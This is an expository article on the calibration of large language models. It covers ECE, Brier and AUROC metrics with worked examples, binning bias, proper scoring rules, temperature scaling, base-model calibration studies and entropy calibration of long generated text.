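# Calibration of large generative models and the decisions made from their probabilities

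## What calibration is and how it is measured

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the predicted events happen. A weather service is calibrated at 70% if it rains on about 70% of the days for which it gave a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, a large language model is calibrated at 70% if about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.7 are right. The model is overconfident if fewer are right and underconfident if more are.

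Weather forecasters worked on calibration before machine learning researchers did. In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for probability forecasts. Machine learning researchers began studying calibration seriously after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed that image classifiers of the time were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but also much more overconfident. Checking calibration has still not become widespread. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the technical reports of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none gave a calibration figure, though each included dozens of benchmark results.

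### From next tokens to a probability of being right

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a number (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. To generate text, a program draws a token from this distribution, appends it and repeats. The probability that a prompt $x$ leads to a whole answer, made up of the tokens $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_n$, is the product of the steps:

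$$P(a_1 a_2 \dots a_n \mid x) = P(a_1 \mid x) \cdot P(a_2 \mid x, a_1) \cdots P(a_n \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$$

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of that whole text following the prompt. The probability of a text is not the probability that its answer is correct. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. Each string may have a modest probability even if the model hardly ever names another city.

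To talk about calibration one needs two things for each answer: a score $S$ between 0 and 1 that somebody reads as confidence, and an outcome $Y$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is calibrated when

$$E[Y \mid S] = S$$

that is, when among all answers with score $s$ the share of right ones is $s$. The average runs over some population of questions, and without a population the definition has no content. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, press this point with an extreme case. Take a score that is perfectly calibrated over a benchmark and look only at the questions the model got wrong: there, every confidence above zero is too high. Less artificially, a score may be calibrated over a mixture of trivia and law because it is too low on the trivia and too high on the law. "This model is well calibrated"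 is shorthand for a claim about one score on one set of questions.

### Confidence signals, and why they disagree

The confidence signal that takes the least compute to obtain is the token probability. On a multiple-choice question, the answer is one letter, and the probability of that letter serves as the confidence. For longer answers, the product of the token probabilities shrinks with every token, so researchers commonly use their geometric mean.

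Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question ten or twenty times, group the answers by meaning (usually with a second model), and take the share of answers in the largest group. This share is called the model's semantic confidence. It counts different wordings of the same answer together, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". However, it requires many more runs, and the scale is coarse, since ten samples can only give confidence in steps of 0.1.

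One can also ask a model for its confidence as a percentage. This works with any chatbot, and it is the only one of these numbers that an ordinary user sees.

There is no strong reason to expect the three to agree. The share of samples that give an answer measures the probability that the model *produces* it. Matta and colleagues distinguish this from the probability that the answer is *correct*, and note that much of the literature on sampling implicitly assumes the two are equal. If a misconception is common in the training text, a model may repeat it in ten samples out of ten. A stated percentage is itself generated text. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes two possible sources for it: a readout of the same token probabilities that produced the answer, or a separate evaluation of the answer that draws on partly independent signals.

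*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that on MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question, models' stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the token probability for the same answers. The models were weak, answering only 16 to 29% of the questions correctly, so the gaps may not be the same size in stronger systems.

Even a single confidence signal, such as token probability, can change with how it is measured. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four question sets. They kept each answer, its stated percentage and its mark as right or wrong fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had actually produced the answer. Rescaling could correct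 the change in level, but the ranking of the answers also changed. The token score's AUROC, a measure defined below on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of right from wrong, rose from 0.568 to 0.757. The stated percentages had an AUROC of 0.702 in both cases, so on average they separated right from wrong answers better than the token score did after the bare question, but worse than it did after the original prompt.

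A model's stated confidence also depends on how it is asked for. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. The numbers and the labels were barely correlated (0.126). Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher. Yet in more than a quarter of those 13,121 cases, the model passed on the same question when a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost two. Under that scoring, passing makes sense only when the chance of being right is below two-thirds.

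### A hundred questions, measured three ways

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 50 of them it gives a confidence of 0.9 and gets 35 right. On the other 50 it gives 0.6 and gets 30 right. It is overconfident at 0.9, where 70% of its answers are right, and calibrated at 0.6.

A reliability diagram plots this, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. Each point represents a group of answers with similar confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Here the point for 0.6 is on the diagonal and the point for 0.9 is 0.2 below it. The diagram alone does not show how many answers each point represents, so careful authors add a histogram.

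The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into a number. One sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ groups, or bins, by confidence, and averages the distance from the diagonal, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where acc is the share of right answers in the bin and conf is the average confidence. For the hundred questions this gives half of 0.2 plus half of 0, or 0.10.

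The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence $p_i$ and outcome $y_i$, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A right answer given with 0.9 confidence has a squared error of 0.01, and a wrong one has a squared error of 0.81. At 0.6 confidence, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36. The average over the hundred questions is 0.245.

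AUROC measures discrimination: how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the numbers are. (The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic, a curve from signal detection.) It is the probability that a right answer, picked at random, has a higher confidence than a wrong one picked at random, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{right}} > S_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_{\text{right}} = S_{\text{wrong}})$$

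Pairing each of the 65 right answers with each of the 35 wrong ones gives 2,275 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 700 of them, and 1,125 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives a score of about 0.555, so the model's confidence is only slightly better than a coin toss at picking out its mistakes.

Changing every 0.9 to 0.7 and leaving the other confidences alone lowers ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.225, but AUROC doesn't change because the answers stay in the same order. Replacing every confidence with 0.65, the model's overall accuracy, also gives an ECE of zero, but the user then has no information about which answers to trust.

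| Confidences | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as given | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.555 |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.555 |
| 0.65 for every answer | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.5 |

The constant gets a better Brier score than the model's original confidences. A standard decomposition from weather forecasting, due to Allan Murphy, explains why. The Brier score equals a calibration error (called reliability, where smaller is better), minus a term for how much accuracy differs between the groups (called resolution), plus the variance of the outcomes. For the original confidences that is 0.020 − 0.0025 + 0.2275. The information in the model's confidences lowers the score by 0.0025, but its overconfidence raises it by eight times as much.

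A low ECE can mislead in the same way with real models. On 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had every signal, stated confidence, mapped to probabilities and recalibrated, had an ECE of 0.037, against 0.070 for agreement among samples. Its ECE was low mostly because its probabilities stayed close to the average accuracy of 28%. Choosing by ECE alone would select stated confidence, even though agreement among samples had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171).

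Differences in accuracy also complicate comparisons of calibration between models. If two models give every answer a confidence of 0.9, and one is right 85% of the time and the other 60%, their ECEs are 0.05 and 0.30. The more accurate model is better calibrated under the definition, but its confidence is not necessarily more useful for finding its errors. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.67 between accuracy and calibration scores of this kind, where lower scores are better, across the main model families.

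### The trouble with bins

ECE was easy to compute for the hundred questions because the confidences took only two values. Real confidences spread over the whole range, so whoever computes ECE has to choose bins, usually ten or fifteen of equal width.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a wide bin. If 40 of the 50 answers at 0.6 had been right instead of 30, the model's confidence would be 0.2 too low in that bin and 0.2 too high in the other, giving an ECE of 0.20. With a single bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.75, and ECE would be zero. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) showed that binning underestimates the calibration error of continuous scores in general.

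Narrow bins, by contrast, tend to inflate ECE because each holds few answers. If ten answers each have a 70% chance of being right, the share that are right will typically differ from 0.7 by about 0.14 by chance. ECE takes absolute values, so these differences add up instead of cancelling out. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 examples and 15 bins each time, and found that the estimate was systematically too high. Bins with equal numbers of answers had less bias than bins of equal width. Choosing a recalibration method by the usual estimate gave the best method for three of ten image classifiers, while choosing by a less biased estimate gave it for seven.

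The exact ECE, computed without bins, can also jump when the probabilities barely change. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns 0.5 to every yes-or-no question in a set where half the answers are yes. Its ECE is zero. If the probability moves to 0.501 where the answer is yes and 0.499 where it is no, ECE rises to 0.499, although the model has, if anything, improved. Binned ECE shows this jump only if the number of equal-width bins is even, because 0.5 is then a bin edge.

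An ECE of 0.2 on a few thousand answers is real miscalibration under any sensible binning, but a difference of 0.02 between two systems may not be real. Chidambaram and colleagues compared binned ECE with a smoothed version without these jumps on standard image classifiers and got nearly the same values. Kim and Kang found that switching the estimator moved their comparison between stated and token confidence by at most 0.027, while changing the text before the answer moved it by 0.287. But a signal that Ghosh and colleagues read from the models' internal activations had an ECE of 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10, on the same 842 questions. Newer estimators such as *V-ECE* (2026) replace the bins with a fitted classifier.

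### Proper scoring rules and the pretraining loss

A forecaster who wants a low ECE can get one by always giving the average. The Brier score does not allow this trick to beat an honest forecast. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and the forecaster reports $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is lowest exactly when $p = q$. A score with this property, where the best policy is to report the probability one believes, is a proper scoring rule.

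Cross-entropy is another, and it happens to be the loss that developers minimise in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. At each position the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the true frequencies of the possible next tokens are $q_k$ and the model gives $p_k$, the expected loss is

$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k + \sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

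The first term on the right does not depend on the model. The second term is never negative and is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are the same. So the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, and any model that matches them is calibrated on next tokens.

That describes the minimum of the loss, which training may not reach. Guo and colleagues' overconfident classifiers were also trained on cross-entropy. Once such a network gets nearly all its training examples right, it can lower the training loss further by raising its confidence, which makes it overconfident on new examples. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that language models can become calibrated without reaching the minimum. If a model were right only 60% of the time when its semantic confidence was 70%, shifting some probability away from its most probable answer in those cases would lower the loss,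 and training should find such a simple improvement. But the adjustment has to begin at the first token, so the network must have some internal estimate of what its answer will be before it produces any of it.

The argument also concerns text as people wrote it. Where the text is reliably mistaken, matching it means reproducing the mistake at full confidence.

### Repairing the numbers afterwards

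Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities without changing the model. It applies a function fitted on labelled examples that the model should not have trained on.

Temperature scaling is the simplest such map. It divides all the logits $z_k$ by one number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and one below 1 sharpens it. Users of language models do the same thing by hand when they adjust the temperature setting to get more or less varied text. To recalibrate, one picks the $T$ with the lowest cross-entropy on the labelled set. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that this is an easy problem with a single solution as long as the model makes at least one mistake on that set. If it makes none, which can happen when the set is small, the best fit pushes every top probability towards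 1, whereas most people recalibrate to lower those probabilities.

Temperature scaling is unlikely to overfit because it has only one parameter. Guo and colleagues used it to cut the ECE of a 110-layer image network from 16.5% to 1.3%. A linear map with about ten thousand parameters raised the network's ECE to 25.5%.

Isotonic regression instead fits a non-decreasing step function from old confidence to new, choosing the steps that minimise squared error. On the hundred questions it lowers 0.9 to 0.7 and leaves 0.6 unchanged, which is the correction shown in the table. Temperature scaling cannot change one without changing the other. If the questions are yes-or-no, the best single temperature is about 2.4, which lowers 0.9 to 0.71 but also lowers 0.6 to 0.54, leaving an ECE of about 0.035. Because isotonic regression is more flexible, it easily fits noise in small samples. On Guo and colleagues'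 network it reduced ECE only to 5.0%.

Temperature scaling never changes which answer to a question ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property. Temperature scaling can still change which of two questions the model is more confident about. Suppose the model gives 0.50 to each of two answers on one question, and on another gives 0.55 to one answer and 0.01 to each of 45 others. A temperature of 2 leaves the top probability on the first question at 0.50 and lowers the top probability on the second from 0.55 to 0.14. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two confidences, but it can make them equal. If the answers at 0.9 had been right less often than those at 0.6, it would have given both groups the same value.

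### When the order is enough

Some decisions use only the order of the candidates. Someone picking the most promising of sixteen drafts, or the ten least reliable answers to check each day, will make the same choices whether the scores are 0.9 and 0.6 or 0.09 and 0.06. These decisions depend on discrimination, and recalibrating with a strictly increasing map doesn't change them. Even here, AUROC is an imperfect guide, because a score can have a high AUROC by separating easy questions from hard ones and still be useless for choosing between two answers to the same question.

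The exact values of probabilities matter when they are compared or combined with other quantities, such as a cost, a price or another probability. Suppose a rule accepts every answer with a probability above 0.8, and its designer expects one error in ten. The rule would accept the fifty answers at 0.9, and three in ten of those would be wrong. Ranking can also depend on the exact values if the candidates differ in worth. A 0.9 chance of 10 dollars has an expected value of 9 dollars, so it looks better than a 0.6 chance of 14 dollars, which has an expected value of 8.40. But if the true frequency is 0.7 instead of 0.9, the first option is worth only 7 dollars and the second is the better choice. Probabilities that are calibrated across all answers may not be calibrated for the answers that pass a filter, because those answers are a different population.

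## Base models of different sizes answering questions

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not trained further. Its size is its number of parameters, the weights that training adjusts, so a 52B model has 52 billion parameters. The pretraining loss favours calibrated token probabilities, but it is less obvious that calibration should extend to whole answers or improve with size.

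### Lettered options in 2022

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic reported early evidence that larger base models are better calibrated in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They tested models with 800M, 3B, 12B and 52B parameters by showing each one questions with lettered options and reading off the probability of each letter as the next token. The questions came from all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG Bench, a large collaborative collection of tests, and from several other sets, including MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options include common misconceptions.

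ECE fell as model size increased in almost all cases, and it fell further when the prompt began with five solved examples. The largest model was close to the diagonal of the reliability diagram even on TruthfulQA and on a set of logic questions that were hard for it.

These results depended on the format. In BIG Bench's default format, the options have no letters and the model has to write out its choice, which gave poorer calibration. With letters, each option is a single token, so the model cannot split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

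Larger models were more accurate and better calibrated, but their better calibration did not simply follow from their better accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration error across the BIG Bench tasks.

Replacing the last option of each question with "none of the above" sharply reduced accuracy on MMLU and made calibration much worse, because even the 52B model gave the new option too little probability. Twenty solved examples in the prompt did not help. A model can choose among concrete options by comparing them, but to choose "none of the above" correctly, it has to assess separately whether each of the other options is wrong.

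### Asking a model about its own answers

Kadavath and colleagues obtained such separate assessments by showing the model a question with one proposed answer and asking whether the answer was true or false. They called the probability the model gave to "true" P(True). When the proposed answers came from existing multiple-choice tests and half were correct, the 52B model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

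The model was worse at assessing its own answers. Without solved examples, P(True) was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding twenty examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when smaller models had written them, probably because a model has already given a fair amount of probability to its own wrong answers.

Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them also helped, though more on trivia and arithmetic than on long answers such as computer programs. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right considerably more often than answers overall, and the difference grew with model size.

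In a last set of experiments, Kadavath and colleagues trained the model to predict how often it would answer a question correctly, without showing it a proposed answer. They drew 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained the model to make this prediction through an extra output. They called the prediction P(IK), for "I know". On new trivia questions, the 52B model's predictions were well calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.864. The predictions transferred unevenly to other tasks. On Lambada, where the model supplies the last word of a passage, AUROC was only 0.606 and the predictions were uniformly too low. Their Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 0.5 would have scored. Adding Lambada and two other tasks to the training data improved the score to 0.108.

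P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. It was 18% when the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question.

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) measures only how hard a question is for models in general. They compared two 12B models, pretrained on different text, on the trivia questions that only one of them got right. One model's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions that only it answered correctly and 41% on those that only the other did. For the other model, the averages were 48% and 41%. Some of the signal is therefore specific to the model, but much of it probably reflects general difficulty.

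### Free answers grouped by meaning

Free answers have no letters from which to read a probability, so Nakkiran and colleagues measured semantic confidence in their study of November 2025.

The experiments used four sets of questions with free-form answers: GSM8K (grade-school maths problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level maths), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o). The models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and had between 0.5B and 72B parameters. Each prompt contained five solved examples in one of three styles: a word or short phrase, a full sentence, or, for maths only, reasoning followed by an answer. Counting both base and post-trained versions of the models, there were more than 650 evaluations.

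Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. For short or reasoned answers to maths problems, a program extracted the final answer. For answers in full sentences, a second language model shortened each one to its essential content, and on the factual questions it also grouped answers with the same meaning. They treated the most common answer as the model's answer, then compared confidence with accuracy over up to 10,000 questions per set, using a smoothed version of ECE.

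Nearly all the base models, including those with 1B parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered directly, on all four sets and whether they replied in a word or a sentence. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in for scale, because developers often do not publish how much data and computing power they used to train their models. Among base models answering directly, accuracy and calibration error were uncorrelated.

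A weak model can be calibrated because its samples differ when it does not have the answer. If a small model gives many different answers to a SimpleQA question, its semantic confidence is appropriately low. The measured confidence is slightly too high in these cases. If a model spreads its answers evenly over twenty possibilities, each has a probability of 5%, but the most common answer typically makes up about 12% of 50 samples.

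Even models that are well calibrated in these tests may have room to improve. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* that fitting a single temperature consistently improved semantic calibration and worked better than more flexible corrections to the token probabilities.

### How next-token training could calibrate whole answers

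Nakkiran and colleagues argue that base models acquire calibrated semantic confidence as a by-product of minimising the pretraining loss, although nobody trains them specifically for it. They prove part of this argument and conjecture the rest.

Take again the questions on which a model's semantic confidence is 0.7 but its most common answer is right only 60% of the time. One could change the model by multiplying the probability of every text that gives the most common answer by a factor $e^{\tau}$, then rescaling so that the probabilities again add up to one. Before rescaling they add up to $0.3 + 0.7e^{\tau}$. The average loss on these questions therefore changes by

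$$\Delta(\tau) = \log(0.3 + 0.7e^{\tau}) - 0.6\,\tau$$

At $\tau = 0$ the slope of this function is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, the gap between confidence and accuracy, so making $\tau$ slightly negative lowers the loss. The best factor is about 0.64, which brings confidence down to 0.6 and reduces the loss by about 0.023 per question, in natural-log units. If accuracy had been 0.7, the slope would have been zero and no factor would have lowered the loss, because the function is convex.

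Nakkiran and colleagues prove in general that a model's semantic confidence is perfectly calibrated if and only if no change of this kind lowers its expected loss. The factor may be any function of the confidence within fixed limits. They also prove that a model is nearly calibrated if and only if such changes can lower that loss at most slightly.

A language model cannot rescale whole texts directly, because it produces one token at a time. To get the same effect, it has to adjust each next-token probability:

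$$P'(a_i \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}) \propto P(a_i \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})\,\bigl[1 + (e^{\tau}-1)\,g_i\bigr]$$

Here $g_i$ is the probability, after the token $a_i$, that the finished text will give the model's most common answer. Suppose that answer is "Paris", and the model's confidence in it is 0.7 but should be 0.6. If the text begins with "Paris", $g_i$ is 1, and rescaling lowers the probability of "Paris" by a seventh. If it begins with "Rome", $g_i$ is 0, and rescaling raises the probability of "Rome" by a third. If it begins with "The", $g_i$ may still be 0.7, in which case the probability of "The" stays the same and the adjustment comes later, when the model names the city.

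To make these adjustments, the network needs an estimate of $g_i$ at every token and its overall confidence of 0.7, which determines the factor. It has to predict what its own answer will be, but it does not need the right answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given these estimates, a small circuit added to the network can make the adjustments.

This shows that the network could represent the change, but not that training would find it. The argument therefore also assumes that pretraining leaves no improvement the network could easily learn. An earlier theorem about minimising the loss over a family of slightly larger networks partly supports this assumption. It also fits developers' practice of watching the loss on text outside the training set and stopping before it starts to rise. People training image classifiers, by contrast, often continue past that point because they care about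 accuracy.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, provide some evidence for this assumption at the level of single tokens. They took 45 base models, from 7 million to 72 billion parameters, and tried to lower their loss on recent web text by correcting only the probabilities. They fitted each correction on some texts and tested it on others. Temperature scaling gained almost nothing, and more flexible corrections lowered the loss by less than 0.34%. Pretraining therefore seems to leave few easy gains of this kind, although the models may have errors that none of these corrections could express, and predicting web text is not the same as answering questions.

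Another gap in the argument is that it strictly applies only to questions drawn from the same distribution as the training text, and no developer pretrains a model only on GSM8K. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that pretraining text is so varied that models behave as if they had trained on each of the question sets. They would not expect this to hold for TruthfulQA, because that set focuses on misconceptions.

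### Testing the explanation with small adapters

If the explanation is right, a base model should be calibrated where it can predict its own answers before it starts writing. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays fixed. They used five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5B to 14B parameters, and all three answer styles on GSM8K.

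For each question, they drew 50 answers from the original model and kept only the final results. They then trained an adapter to give these results immediately, with the same frequencies. If the original model reached 72 in 30 of the 50 samples, the adapter had to give 72 a probability of 0.6 without any reasoning. On 2,000 questions kept out of training, they measured how far the adapter's probabilities were from the original model's frequencies, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match. The test predicts whether a model is calibrated on a set of questions without using the correct answers.

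In most settings with direct answers, the adapters came close to the original frequencies and the models were well calibrated. When the models answered with reasoning, the adapters were far off and calibration was poor. The same was true of the 0.5B model when it answered in full sentences. This exception may be the experiment's best evidence that calibration is linked to how close the adapters come, because the larger models had neither problem in that style. But the comparison has only 15 points, from one model family and one set of questions. Most of the contrast is between reasoning and direct answers, and reasoning could harm calibration for some other reason.

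### Why reasoning makes base models underconfident on maths

When base models wrote out their reasoning on the two maths sets, their semantic confidence was too low, even though reasoning makes their answers much more accurate.

Suppose a base model writes 50 solutions to a word problem. It reaches the right total in 28 of them and makes various mistakes in the rest, which end with a dozen different wrong totals. The most common answer is right, but its share is only 0.56. If this happens on most problems, the most common answer is right nearly every time while the model's confidence stays far below 1. Nakkiran and colleagues found this pattern on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always right but had only a weak plurality.

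In this example, 0.56 is the correct probability that a solution picked at random is right, but it is too low as the probability that the most common answer is right. The model is therefore underconfident only if the user takes the majority-vote answer instead of a single sample.

The explanation of calibration in direct answers also suggests why training does not remove this error. Giving more probability to the most common total would lower the loss, but to do so from the first token, the network would have to predict that total before working through the problem. Nakkiran and colleagues write in the version published in 2026 that models cannot predict their final answers before they finish generating.

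Under the theory, confidence can be too high or too low. It is too low here because the wrong solutions reach many different answers. When wrong solutions agree, the model can be highly confident in a wrong answer, and reasoning can make them agree more. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared the same models with and without a reasoning chain, and found that reasoning reduced the number of distinct answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 522 to 339. Reasoning therefore does not always leave the most common answer with a small share, and models trained to reason should not be assumed to be underconfident because base models are.

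### Whether size matters

Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with model size, while Nakkiran and colleagues found no such trend. The results are compatible because the two studies measured confidence differently. The first used the probability a model gave to the letter of a listed option, and the second used the share of a model's free answers that had the same meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues point out this difference themselves.

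Part of the older trend may have come from the format. Solved examples improved calibration in 2022, which suggests that some of the error came from models being unsure how to answer a lettered question. Smaller models may have had more trouble with this. Nakkiran and colleagues put five examples in every prompt. This explanation is a guess, because neither study gave the same models the same questions in both formats.

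More recent base models show no consistent size trend even with lettered options. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on MMLU. They measured the probabilities of the letters and asked for P(True) on each of the four options in turn.

| Base model | Accuracy | ECE, letters | ECE, P(True) | Brier score, P(True) |
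|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 0.066 | 0.191 | 0.193 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 0.057 | 0.027 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 0.043 | 0.164 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 0.040 | 0.133 | 0.142 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 0.062 | 0.021 | 0.188 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 0.103 | 0.043 | 0.180 |

With letters, the larger Llama and Qwen models had slightly lower ECEs, but the differences were too small to mean much. The larger Gemma model had a higher one. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2022 because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues counted the probabilities of all four options, while Kadavath and colleagues counted only the most probable one, which gives a larger ECE. The smallest model in the table is also larger than two of the four models from 2022.

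For P(True), the ECEs are misleading without the Brier scores. Gemma 3 4B has the lowest ECE in that column. Since one option in four is right, a model that gave every option a probability of 0.25 would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. Gemma 3 4B's Brier score of 0.188 is no better than that, so its low ECE is little evidence that it can tell right options from wrong ones. Llama 3.1 70B has almost as low an ECE and a much better Brier score. In all three families the larger model had the better Brier score, so size improved the probabilities overall, even where it did not improve their calibration.

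Model size has only a very small effect on calibration on next tokens. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared the probability of each model's most likely next token with how often that token came next. ECE was between 0.4 and 1.7 percentage points for all ten models in the Pythia family, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. In the Qwen2.5 family, ECE was about 0.7 points lower for the 14B model than for the 0.5B model, with no clear change from 14B to 72B.

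Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that even a calibrated model can miss information in the context. Larger models have lower losses mainly because they extract more of this information, and a model can improve this way without its calibration changing.

Base models are less well calibrated when they state their confidence as a percentage. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the same six base models for a percentage, ECE ranged from 0.17 to 0.52. The larger model had a lower ECE than the smaller one in the Llama and Qwen families, but a higher ECE in the Gemma family.

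Where ECE for stated percentages does fall with size, the model's confidence may not have changed. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a median stated confidence between 0.80 and 1.00 for every combination of model and question set. Larger models had lower ECEs because their accuracy rose towards this nearly constant level. The same models would be badly overconfident on harder questions. Qwen2.5-7B needed almost no recalibration on ARC, a set of science questions, where the best temperature was 0.97, but much more on TruthfulQA, where it was 8.94.

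Most people use post-trained models, but the base model's probabilities can still help them. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the base model to estimate confidence in the answers of its post-trained version. In one variant, a small added component converts the post-trained model's internal activations into those of the base model, and the base model's output layer turns them into probabilities. The method needs no labelled answers, and across five datasets and three model families it reduced ECE by an average of 42.9% compared with the best other methods that need none.

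## Long generated texts and the limits of scale

A story or an encyclopedia article has no single right answer, so researchers can't count how often a model gets it right. They can still check the model's calibration on long texts by comparing its uncertainty about its own writing with how well it predicts human writing.

### Entropy calibration

The uncertainty here is entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability a model gives to its own output. If $q$ is the model and $p$ is the distribution of human text, the model's entropy and its log loss on human text are

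$$H(q) = E_{y \sim q}[-\log q(y)], \qquad L(q) = E_{y \sim p}[-\log q(y)]$$

A model is entropy calibrated if the entropy of the text it generates equals its log loss on human text. The log loss is the cross-entropy that pretraining minimises. Entropy and log loss are usually given per token in nats, the natural-log unit.

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced this comparison and found that four well-known models of the time failed it. GPT-2 was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 23.7 equally likely words at each step on human text, and among 61.2 on its own text. These figures correspond to a log loss of about 3.2 nats and an entropy of about 4.1 nats.

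Text with too much entropy is incoherent, and text with too little is repetitive. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) shows samples from a 14B model continuing Wikipedia articles. The samples below 1 nat per token include a long numbered list of tropical storms. Those around 2.5 nats read like ordinary articles, and those above 5 are gibberish.

Entropy calibration is a weak condition because it compares only two averages, much as ECE does with a single bin. A model that wrote gibberish half the time and repeated itself the other half could still meet the condition.

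### How errors accumulate

During pretraining, a model predicts each token from the human text before it, but when it generates, it predicts from its own earlier output. An odd word creates a context unlike those the model was trained on. Its predictions then become worse and usually more spread out, which makes further odd words more likely. A model that is well calibrated on the next tokens of human text can therefore still drift away from human-like text as it writes.

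Braverman and colleagues prove a limit on this drift. If a model's loss is within $\varepsilon$ nats per token of the best possible, its entropy per token over a text of $T$ tokens can differ from its log loss by at most roughly

$$\sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\,\log M$$

where $M$ is the vocabulary size. Since no model can have more than $\log M$ nats of entropy per token, the bound is uninformative for a text of 1,000 tokens unless $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0005. Low loss on human text therefore guarantees very little about long generated texts, although a model need not do as badly as the bound allows.

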